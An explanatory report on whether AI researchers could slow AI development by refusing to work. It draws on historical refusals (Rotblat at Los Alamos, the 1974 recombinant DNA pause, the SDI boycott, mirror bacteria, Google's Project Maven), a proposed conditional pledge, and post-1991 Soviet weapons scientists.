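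Anthropic also considers choosing problems and judging results to be human strengths for now. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up. If a fifth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can never become more than five times as fast. The people who do that fifth would then be very hard to replace, so automation could give a small group more power to slow development while everyone else loses it.

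Researchers may not keep their power to slow AI development by refusing to work on it. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked its Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. When the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. OpenAI researchers said the company's coding agent had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas they had credited the ideas for its predecessor to people.

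Much of AI progress may not need exceptional judgement. Anthropic argues that most advances come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI agents do well. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, an 11 percent cut in that rate would still leave the models improving about 1.7 times as fast as before.

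A researcher who waits to refuse until AI becomes more dangerous may find that her refusal matters less by then, because AI agents can replace her. Her own work in the meantime may have helped to train them.

The effect of a refusal also depends on the researcher's work. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck because agents write so much of the code. If careful reviewers left, the company could slow down until it replaced them, or it could check less. If it checked less, their refusal would make the work more dangerous without delaying it.

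## When have scientists refused to build something dangerous?

Scientists have refused dangerous work several times, but their refusal has seldom stopped it. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 and have so far refrained from building mirror-image bacteria. But other people continued the work after a physicist left the atomic bomb project and after Google employees opposed a military contract. Thousands of physicists boycotted missile-defence research in the 1980s, probably with little direct effect.

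### Leaving Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote in 1985, describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

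Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had joined for the same reason stayed. The explanation he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test, when refusing to work on the bomb could no longer prevent it. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, these three groups together were a minority, and most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

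Rotblat's departure was unlikely to influence anyone at the time. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily disproved the accusation, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later.

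Rotblat's account of his departure may be too simple. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than his version, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) describes him as the only scientist to walk out of the project, but reports that his papers contradict parts of his story.

Rotblat didn't give up nuclear physics straight away either. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, wanted him back in Liverpool to help rebuild the physics department. Rotblat decided to move into medical physics after the bombing of Japan, and took a post at a London hospital in 1950. Brown says Chadwick warned him that the move would cost him election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, which didn't elect him until he was 86. Rotblat gave up some status for his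 principles, but he always had interesting work to go to.

Rotblat joined the bomb project because of a mistaken belief about Germany's nuclear work. Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, before he reached Los Alamos.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg had already shelved a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria.

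The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. Their participation probably made it easier for others to comply, since the people most likely to overtake them had agreed to wait too. According to Berg, scientists everywhere observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it.

The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still barred a few of the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biology, issued its own guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

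Large private gains came mostly after the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The following year, a university team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the funder had approved it. The team said it later destroyed the results. This violation suggests that the pause was easier to keep in 1974 than it would have been a few years later, though one case doesn't prove that competition would have broken it.

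Genentech and its partners had engineered bacteria to make human insulin by 1978. The feared accidents didn't happen, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules. The biologists never gave up recombinant DNA research, so Asilomar is a better precedent for delaying AI research until there are safety rules than for abandoning it.

### The missile-defence pledge

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as Star Wars, in 1983. It was meant to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The Pentagon presented many inquiries from academics as enthusiasm for the programme. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by writing a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. The signatories called the programme ill conceived and dangerous, and said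 that taking its money would lend it their universities' prestige.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included majorities in 59 physics departments. John Kogut, one of the organisers, told reporters that 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

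The pledge barely reduced the supply of willing researchers. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* quotes a spokesman for the Pentagon's missile-defence office as saying that, early in 1986 alone, scientists sent it 3,000 basic-research proposals it hadn't asked for, and that it had money for only a tenth of them. If four-fifths of those applicants had withdrawn, the office would still have had two for every grant, though they might have been worse on average.

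Most of the signatories also worked in fields that had little to do with the programme, according to James Ionson, the office's chief scientist. He had an obvious interest in belittling the protest, but other evidence partly supports him. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated in 1985 that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in contracts, Physics Today reported. Those who had worked mostly in directly useful subjects such as microwaves and particle beams.

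Most professors could sign the pledge and keep their jobs, giving up only a one-in-ten chance of a grant. They did run some risk of retaliation, since a senior Pentagon official told the Senate that he had little interest in funding outspoken opponents of the department's aims. But staff at industrial and government laboratories had much less control over who funded their work, and for some of them signing would have amounted to promising to resign. Critics at those laboratories instead circulated a letter to Congress that didn't commit anyone to refuse money.

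A few people gave up more. Peter Hagelstein, who designed the X-ray laser that inspired the programme, resigned from Lawrence Livermore, a leading weapons laboratory, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*.

The United States never built the shield. The Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and about $30 billion had produced no workable space-based defence. The boycott may have helped by showing Congress that many physicists thought the plan wouldn't work. Kogut says in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign persuaded many members. But cost, technical failure and the end of the Cold War explain the outcome well enough without it. In 2025 President Trump revived the idea of space-based interceptors in a project called Golden Dome.

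### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). They thought making one was probably at least a decade away.

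Some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror life could have helped to build it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had taken preliminary steps towards a mirror cell when biosecurity experts began to question her about the risks, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. She stopped that work and signed. Craig Venter, whose institute had made the first cell controlled by a synthetic genome, also signed.

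They gave up a fascinating scientific goal but little else. Chemistry World reports that the group judged the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria to be limited, since chemists could make the useful mirror-image molecules in other ways. Adamala could also keep studying ordinary synthetic cells.

Members of one team working on the danger of mirror bacteria say in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating them has stopped. They know of no scientist who still has this as a long-term goal. This is a remarkable result for a voluntary appeal, although few people were pursuing the goal to begin with. BBC Science Focus mentions earlier mirror-life projects funded by the European Union, the United States and China, some as recent as 2019.

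Institutions have been slower to act. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes a statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference marking fifty years since Asilomar that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

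Scientists also disagree about how broad the restriction should be. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article from April 2026.

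This argument matters because the permitted research makes a mirror bacterium easier to build. Chemists are already making longer mirror-image DNA and larger mirror-image proteins, which may have medical uses. So far biologists have only had to give up something they couldn't yet make. If the chemists' work continues for twenty years, building a mirror bacterium may become a much smaller project, and the restraint will then depend on people who never signed anything.

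### Google and Project Maven

Google employees tried to stop work that was already under way. In September 2017 the company took a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Journalists revealed Google's role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen resigned and that more than 700 academics wrote in support of the employees.

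According to The Intercept (2019), Google told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, announced that Google would not support the use of AI for weapons. It would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and healthcare.

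This was a clear victory for the protesters, a dozen of whom left their jobs. The project continued after Google's contract expired in March 2019. Another company took over the work and ran some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the US military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

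In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting the policy, Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Around a thousand employees signed a new letter of protest, and management told staff that it worked with the military "proudly".

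Nolan's interviewees thought employees had lost much of their leverage. Layoffs had made them more cautious, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists through which they organised in 2018. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products.

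Some employees resigned over the Pentagon contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, opposed it from inside the company and later published his reasons for leaving in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, stopped work the day after the contract was announced, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil", according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Neither resignation is known to have changed the contract.

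### When refusal holds

Whether a refusal holds probably depends on how many people can do the work, how much they stand to gain from it, what else they could do, whether funders or the law support the refusal, and whether they believe a rival is ahead.

| Case | People able to do the work | Private gain | Other interesting work | Funders and law | Rival feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | Thousands | Small | Yes | Government wanted the bomb | Germany, until late 1944 |
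| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Probably hundreds | Small at first | Plenty | Main US funder adopted rules | None |
| Missile defence, 1985 | Thousands | Research grants | Plenty | Government paid for the work | Soviet Union |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Probably dozens | Small | Plenty | Growing support, no general ban | None |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Staff of several companies | $250 million a year hoped for | Plenty | Pentagon wanted the work | Other countries' militaries |
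| Advanced AI, 2026 | About 5,000 technical staff | Often millions of dollars each | Yes, usually for less pay | No binding halt | Other companies, and China |

The two cases where restraint held are alike in almost every column, so nobody can tell from them which condition mattered most. The other cases give some clues. Rotblat is the only Los Alamos scientist known to have left because the German threat had disappeared, so removing a rival doesn't by itself make people stop. Google's engineers had plenty of other interesting work, which made it easier for them to refuse but didn't stop Palantir from taking on the project.

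Official support may be the most useful condition to change. Grant requirements brought the biologists' voluntary rules closer to law before much money was at stake. The physicists and Google's employees, by contrast, were trying to deny the government something it wanted and could buy elsewhere.

AI researchers are in a worse position than the biologists in nearly every way. They would also have to give up more of their work. Berg's colleagues put off a few experiments and Adamala dropped one goal, but a pretraining researcher who stopped capability research would give up her whole job.

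### A conditional pledge

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post inspired partly by the mirror-life case, proposed that AI researchers each promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each leading developer made the same promise. The post does not specify *K* or *N*. Its provisional list of developers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

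Researchers could keep the promise by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, by walking out, or by coming to work and agreeing to do only safety research. The first step would be to survey employees on which version, if any, they would sign. If enough were willing, a secure website would collect pledges under real names and keep them confidential until the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of pledges at each developer without naming the developers.

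The condition is meant to remove the fear of acting alone. Suppose that stopping for six months would cost a researcher $500,000, and that she values the effect of her own absence on AI risk at $50,000. If she stopped alone, she would lose ten times what she gained, so she keeps working. If *N* is 100, at least 700 people across the seven developers would have to stop. If she values each of their absences as much as her own, the combined effect is worth at least $35 million to her, and stopping still costs her only $500,000. She loses nothing until enough people sign. Because the threshold applies to every developer, she also needn't fear that her employer will be the only one to lose people.

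The condition doesn't remove the temptation to leave it to others to stop. If 150 of her colleagues have pledged and only 100 are needed, her own absence is again worth just $50,000 to her, and she might prefer to break her promise. Publishing the names once the condition is met would help, because she would then be breaking her promise in public.

A single value of *N* would also be much more demanding for some developers than for others. A hundred people is half of the team DeepSeek credited for its V3 model, but only 9 percent of the people Google listed for Gemini 1.5. A percentage would be fairer, though harder to check when companies don't publish staff lists.

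Even a successful stoppage might delay AI very little. If a tenth of a developer's researchers stopped work for six months, and output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, output would fall by about 5 percent and the developer would lose a little over a week of progress. The author hopes a stoppage would also push governments to act, which is probably the better reason to attempt one. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help with a possible slowdown, but a pledge would show how many of its signatories were willing to give something up for a slowdown.

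The author expects serious obstacles. Employers could dismiss people who walked out, and some researchers don't have the savings to go without pay. Many researchers in the United States are foreigners, and someone on an H-1B work visa who lost her job would have 60 days to find another sponsor.

The organisers would also struggle to confirm that each person works at a particular developer without alerting the employer. The author concludes that there is no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. A leak before the condition was met would expose people to retaliation for a stoppage that might never happen. Companies could also see from the public tallies that a stoppage was close and have time to offer bonuses to anyone who stayed.

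Researchers in China might face government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job, and they have fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. The pledge might never take effect if it required *N* people at DeepSeek and Alibaba, but some Western researchers might refuse to sign if it left those companies out. The author doesn't know how many would refuse. A long pause could fail even if only a few American companies stayed out. One commenter estimated that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The author agreed that these developers weren't far behind and that researchers might be losing their chance to have a major impact.

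## Did Soviet weapons scientists sell their knowledge after 1991?

A few Soviet weapons scientists sold their knowledge after 1991 or tried to, but the known cases involve a tiny share of the tens of thousands of people who had something to sell. Their government often failed to pay them while several foreign governments wanted what they knew, so refusing was harder for them than for Joseph Rotblat, Google's engineers and the biologists of 1974, who all had good work to go to. Practical circumstances probably restrained the Soviet scientists more than conscience did. Most found other ways to earn a living, the security services still watched the most sensitive sites, and few buyers could have done much with a single expert.

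### An unpaid workforce

The Soviet ministry responsible for nuclear power and weapons employed 1.1 million people, most of whom knew nothing that would help anyone build a bomb. In a chapter of Sokolski and Riisager's *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (2002), Mark Kramer, a Harvard specialist on Russia, estimates how many had useful knowledge. The table combines his figures with a count for the biological programme from Tucker and Vogel's *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How* (2000).

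| Programme | People in weapons work | People with the most sensitive knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 150,000 to 160,000 | 2,000 to 4,000, plus 10,000 to 15,000 in vital supporting work |
| Biological | About 65,000 | About 7,000 |
| Chemical | Perhaps 10,000 around 2000 | About 3,500 |

Even fewer people could design a nuclear weapon. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the US Senate in January 1992 that the number was one or two thousand, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*. The Heritage Foundation thought that far more people, tens or even hundreds of thousands, had missile skills that would be useful abroad.

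Kramer concludes that 60,000 to 75,000 specialists across all the programmes posed the greatest danger. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives a similar total, with a core of 10,000 to 20,000 in Russia and another 40,000 to 50,000 whose knowledge could interest hostile states.

Many nuclear specialists lived in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps and which outsiders needed a pass to enter. In return they had higher pay, better food and usually free housing, according to Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal's introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001). After the Soviet collapse, nuclear experts went months or longer without pay. The director of a warhead assembly plant in the closed city of Sarov said in 1994 that his was perhaps the only enterprise in the sector still paying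 wages regularly. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who ran the weapons design centre at Snezhinsk, killed himself. Workers in the nuclear weapons complex went on strike over unpaid wages at least twice.

Most of the nuclear specialists kept their jobs, however. The weapons institutes and factories still employed 125,000 to 130,000 people in early 2001, by Kramer's count. Biologists and chemists were more likely to lose theirs. A leading biological weapons institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, according to Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The main chemical weapons institute in Moscow had laid off about half its scientists by the autumn of 1995, Tucker and Vogel report.

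### What they said they would do

In a 1999 survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, the Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov questioned hundreds of specialists in five closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. More than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month.

| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
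| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse living conditions than in 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Wanted to work abroad | 9% or 14% | 25% |
| Approved of or envied people who had left Russia | 21% | 42% |

Carnegie's summary of Tikhonov's study puts the share of nuclear specialists who wanted to work abroad at 14 percent, while Kramer, citing the same study, puts it at 9 percent. The two figures may come from different survey questions. Either way, missile specialists were more willing to leave than nuclear specialists, even though they reported less hardship, so poverty alone doesn't explain who wanted to go.

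The share who wanted to work abroad had also fallen steeply from 1992, when it was 46 percent of those interviewed at nuclear weapons facilities and 72 percent at missile plants. Departures can't explain most of the change. The nuclear weapons workforce shrank by less than a fifth over the decade, so even if everyone who left had wanted to work abroad, about a third of those who stayed would still have wanted to. Many people must have changed their minds, although they were still very poor. Some may have answered the first survey while excited that the borders had just opened.

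Of those who still wanted to work abroad, only a third of the nuclear specialists and a fifth of the missile specialists were looking for a foreign job. Western Europe and North America were the most popular destinations. Nuclear specialists most often ruled out Iraq (59 percent), followed by Pakistan (42 percent), Libya (33 percent) and Iran (24 percent).

These refusals could have come from fear of war, dislike of the climate or prejudice as easily as from worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Sixteen percent of the specialists ruled out Israel, the same share that ruled out North Korea. One respondent didn't mind where the money came from, saying "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing." Twenty-one percent of missile specialists said they would work in another country's military industry, though they may have been thinking of a Western country.

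People in a closed city also had good reason to be careful about how they answered a stranger's questions, so the true share willing to work for a foreign military was probably higher than the survey found.

### The known cases

The largest known attempt was in 1992, when a group of missile experts from Miass, in the Urals, boarded a plane in Moscow bound for Pyongyang and the authorities took them off it at the last minute. Pikayev and Wolfsthal mention some information that representatives of the group had already visited North Korea to look at the living and working conditions. This is good evidence that a whole group was ready to go, and that they stayed because the security services stopped them, not because they changed their minds.

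The most important case is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at the Snezhinsk nuclear weapons centre for about thirty years until 1989. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives technology suited to a nuclear weapon. Three separate sources, including the expert himself, had confirmed to the agency that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. The IAEA didn't name him, but Albright, Brannan and colleagues identified him as Danilenko in *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program*.

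The dispute is about what Danilenko taught. In an implosion bomb, ordinary explosives surround a core of uranium or plutonium and must go off at many points almost simultaneously, so that the shock wave squeezes the core evenly. Explosions can also turn carbon into tiny diamonds, which have industrial uses, and Danilenko helped pioneer this method in the 1960s. He says he went to Iran only to help set up diamond production. *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (Global Issues, 2011) reports an interview in which he said he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics." IPS News accepts his account and criticises the IAEA for not investigating his diamond work independently.

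Danilenko's denial is hard to fully accept. In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, Gorwitz traces his publications and finds that he belonged to a group at Snezhinsk that studied inward-moving explosions and how to measure them, which are central problems in bomb design. The man who hired him in Iran ran the Physics Research Center, which Gorwitz says was responsible for the country's nuclear weapons work. Danilenko told the IAEA he couldn't rule out that the Iranians had used his information for other purposes. According to the IAEA, Iran set off a hemispherical charge in 2003, after he had left, and recorded the explosion with optical fibres and a high-speed camera. The agency thought his work had helped with both the firing system and the measurements.

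The IAEA said in its final assessment in 2015 that a large steel cylinder Iran installed at its Parchin military complex matched an explosives chamber in the expert's publications, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. But anyone could have read those publications. Danilenko probably gave Iran useful training in explosives, and he should have suspected that it might help Iran build a bomb, but nobody has shown publicly that he meant it to.

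Biologists received the most tempting offers. The New York Times reported in December 1998 that Iran was offering former bioweapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when many weren't even receiving their usual $100 a month. Tucker's article says that most of them turned Iran down, but that Russian scientists knew of at least five colleagues who had gone to Iran. This is second-hand, and Kramer found no hard evidence that any Russian had moved there specifically to work on weapons of mass destruction. The five may have gone to do ordinary biology, or may only have told their colleagues that they were.

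Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Obolensk institute, tried to find a buyer for his knowledge. In his 1995 memoir, he says he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The following year he approached the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. Neither replied. His account is believable because it doesn't flatter him, and it shows that even a senior expert who was willing to sell could fail to find a buyer.

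Some knowledge moved through institutions. Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg trained Iranian students until July 1998, when the Russian government closed the programme on national security grounds. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, call this "brain drain through training." It isn't publicly known what the students learned or whether they used it on missiles. In 1992 Russia and Syria agreed to set up a centre in Syria to study, among other things, defence against chemical weapons. Three of the Russians who took part had reportedly worked on novichok, a family of very toxic nerve agents. Anatoliy Kuntsevich, a former general in the chemical troops, faced charges in 1995 of shipping 800 kilograms of nerve-agent ingredients to Syrian buyers, but prosecutors later dropped them.

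In 2017 Michael Elleman, a missile analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued that North Korea's new long-range missiles used a modified Soviet engine that had probably come from Ukraine or Russia. Ukraine denied supplying it, and US intelligence officials thought North Korea could make such engines itself. If Elleman was right, North Korea may have bought finished engines, with or without help from experts. Earlier, in 2012, a Ukrainian court had jailed two North Koreans for trying to photograph secret missile documents.

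| Case | Evidence that someone was willing | Evidence that weapons knowledge reached the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Miass engineers, 1992 | Strong | None, since they never left |
| Domaradskij, 1992–93 | Strong, from his own memoir | None, since nobody replied |
| Danilenko in Iran, about 1996–2002 | He certainly went, but his purpose is disputed | Moderate |
| Biologists in Iran, 1990s | Moderate, from colleagues | Weak |
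| Iranian students in St Petersburg, to 1998 | Strong that the university taught them | Unknown |
| Chemical weapons experts and Syria, 1990s | Moderate | Weak |
| Ukrainian or Russian missile engines, before 2017 | Weak | Disputed |

The evidence for other reports is even weaker. Newspapers reported that Soviet weapons scientists were in Algeria, Brazil, Libya, Paraguay and several other countries, but Kramer says no credible evidence confirmed these stories. Pikayev and Wolfsthal mention unconfirmed reports from 2000 that three experts had joined the Taliban.

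### Sales without emigration

Scientists could sell their knowledge without going abroad. Tucker suggests that some could have been "moonlighting by modem," helping foreign weapons projects by e-mail or fax while keeping their jobs in Russia. Others could have sold copies of documents, or worked at home for a foreign front company. Published lists of cases would not include anyone who did this without being caught.

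Governments were also poorly placed to detect scientists selling their knowledge. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal the containers, but the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, pointed out that no comparable international system existed for weapons expertise. Sharon Weiner of American University writes in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* that American programmes tended to assume an expert who sold his knowledge would move abroad, so they paid too little attention to the internet and to what scientists said at conferences in places like Iran. The public didn't learn of Danilenko's work in Iran until about fifteen years after it began.

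Even so, there would have to be a great many hidden cases to change the conclusion that few specialists passed on what they knew. Danilenko, the five biologists in Iran and the three chemical weapons experts in Syria make nine people who may have done so. If only one case in twenty came to light, the real number would be about 180, or 0.3 percent of 60,000 specialists.

A low percentage is only partly reassuring. Zinberg's *The Missing Link* (1995) observes that if five weapons experts go to work for Iran or Libya, it hardly matters whether 100 or 100,000 of their colleagues emigrate elsewhere. A single bomb designer in the right place could do more harm than a hundred technicians. The record is good evidence that most Soviet specialists didn't sell their knowledge, but weaker evidence that the sales did little damage.

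### Why a hundredfold raise wasn't enough

Western officials had expected many more Soviet weapons scientists to sell their knowledge, because an offer of $5,000 a month was a hundred times what most people in the nuclear cities earned. In a briefing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argue that a simple supply-and-demand model overlooks the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of cases low. They also warn that the danger extended beyond scientists to technicians, retired staff and administrators.

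Several weak barriers in a row can stop nearly everyone. Suppose 60,000 people have valuable knowledge and 20 percent of them would work for a foreign military, about the share Tikhonov found among missile specialists. To use invented fractions for the remaining steps, suppose one in twenty of these people gets an offer, one in ten of those prefers it to anything else he could do, and half of those get past the security services. Then 30 people would leave. If greater poverty doubled the share willing to go, 60 would leave, so a fall in pay need not make large numbers leave.

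The Soviet security system was one barrier to selling weapons knowledge. According to the National Research Council's *Proliferation Concerns* (1997), it relied on continuous monitoring of people, because only people could steal things. Penalties for breaking the rules remained severe after 1991, and few residents of the closed cities had foreign contacts or knew how to find work abroad. But the system was decaying. Institutes that couldn't meet their payrolls invited foreign visitors and used technical information to attract customers, apparently with little thought for export rules. An agreement with the United States covered the whereabouts of only several hundred nuclear scientists, according to Zinberg.

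The best-documented cases fit the idea that controls mattered where they were still strong. Danilenko had left Snezhinsk before the Soviet Union fell. Miass was more open than the nuclear cities, and the biologists who met Iranian delegations often worked at institutes with civilian business. But missile specialists were also keener to leave to begin with, and more of the biologists had lost their jobs. Without a comparison between similar people under strict and loose controls, it isn't possible to say how much the controls restrained people.

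Patriotism and family ties also kept people at home. Tucker writes that few Russians wanted to live in an alien culture away from friends and relatives, even for more money. The 1992 surveys found that the best and most experienced nuclear weapons specialists weren't interested in working abroad, perhaps because they had the most status to lose. Aleksei Khokhlov, a physicist with several foreign offers, said his roots were in Russia and he wanted to develop science there. Such feelings would discourage a move to Boston as well as one to Tehran, so they aren't evidence of a moral objection to spreading weapons. They would also do little to stop someone from selling documents without leaving home.

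Legal work was probably the most important alternative to selling weapons knowledge. Kramer cites an estimate that at least five times as many Russian scientists moved into other parts of the economy in 1992 and 1993 as went abroad. Young people were especially likely to leave for business. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, writes that few weapons experts had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to try to make a living as traders and handymen. Among those who stayed, most nuclear specialists took second jobs, and some scientists received foreign research grants.

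Scientists who wanted to go abroad could also do so legally. Estimates of how many left range from about 2,000 a year to a Russian ministry's figure of 90,000 in 1991 alone, probably because some counts include anyone with technical training and others only working researchers. The estimates agree more closely on where people went. According to the ministry, 45 percent went to Israel, 38 percent to Germany and 12 percent to the United States. Weapons specialists who settled abroad followed the same pattern. A Pentagon official cited by Tucker said that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the main civilian cover for the bioweapons programme, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking such weapons.

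A job in Haifa or Munich offered safety, schools and a future for the children, which a better-paid Iranian contract might not. This helps explain how people desperate for money could refuse $5,000 a month. Kramer thought even the few experts willing to work for hostile governments would have chosen the West if they could. Some people, such as Domaradskij, had no such choice, at least for a time.

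There were also few buyers, since only a handful of governments wanted these weapons and were willing to recruit foreigners. Iraq was under sanctions and weapons inspections for most of the 1990s. Iran and Libya got much of their nuclear technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The IAEA found that this network had helped Iran with the centrifuges that enrich uranium and had given it a document on making uranium metal into bomb parts. Libya received details of how to build the bomb itself. Khan was rich and honoured at home, so the best-known nuclear leak of the period was not caused by scientists going unpaid. But a shortage of buyers can't explain the biologists' record, since Iran approached many of them and most said no.

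Buyers may also have realised that one expert could do little alone. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers, who said their work depended on judgement learned over years of designing and testing. The history of nuclear programmes supports them. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union needed about four even though spies had given it the American design, and Britain needed about five even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If plans and experienced people were enough, the later programmes should have been faster. Part of the delay, however, came from having to build factories for uranium and plutonium, which a designer's knowledge cannot replace.

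Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, it sent detailed instructions and experienced staff. The plant still took several years to succeed. A lone microbiologist in Tehran, with unfamiliar equipment and colleagues who had never done the work, would presumably have found it much harder.

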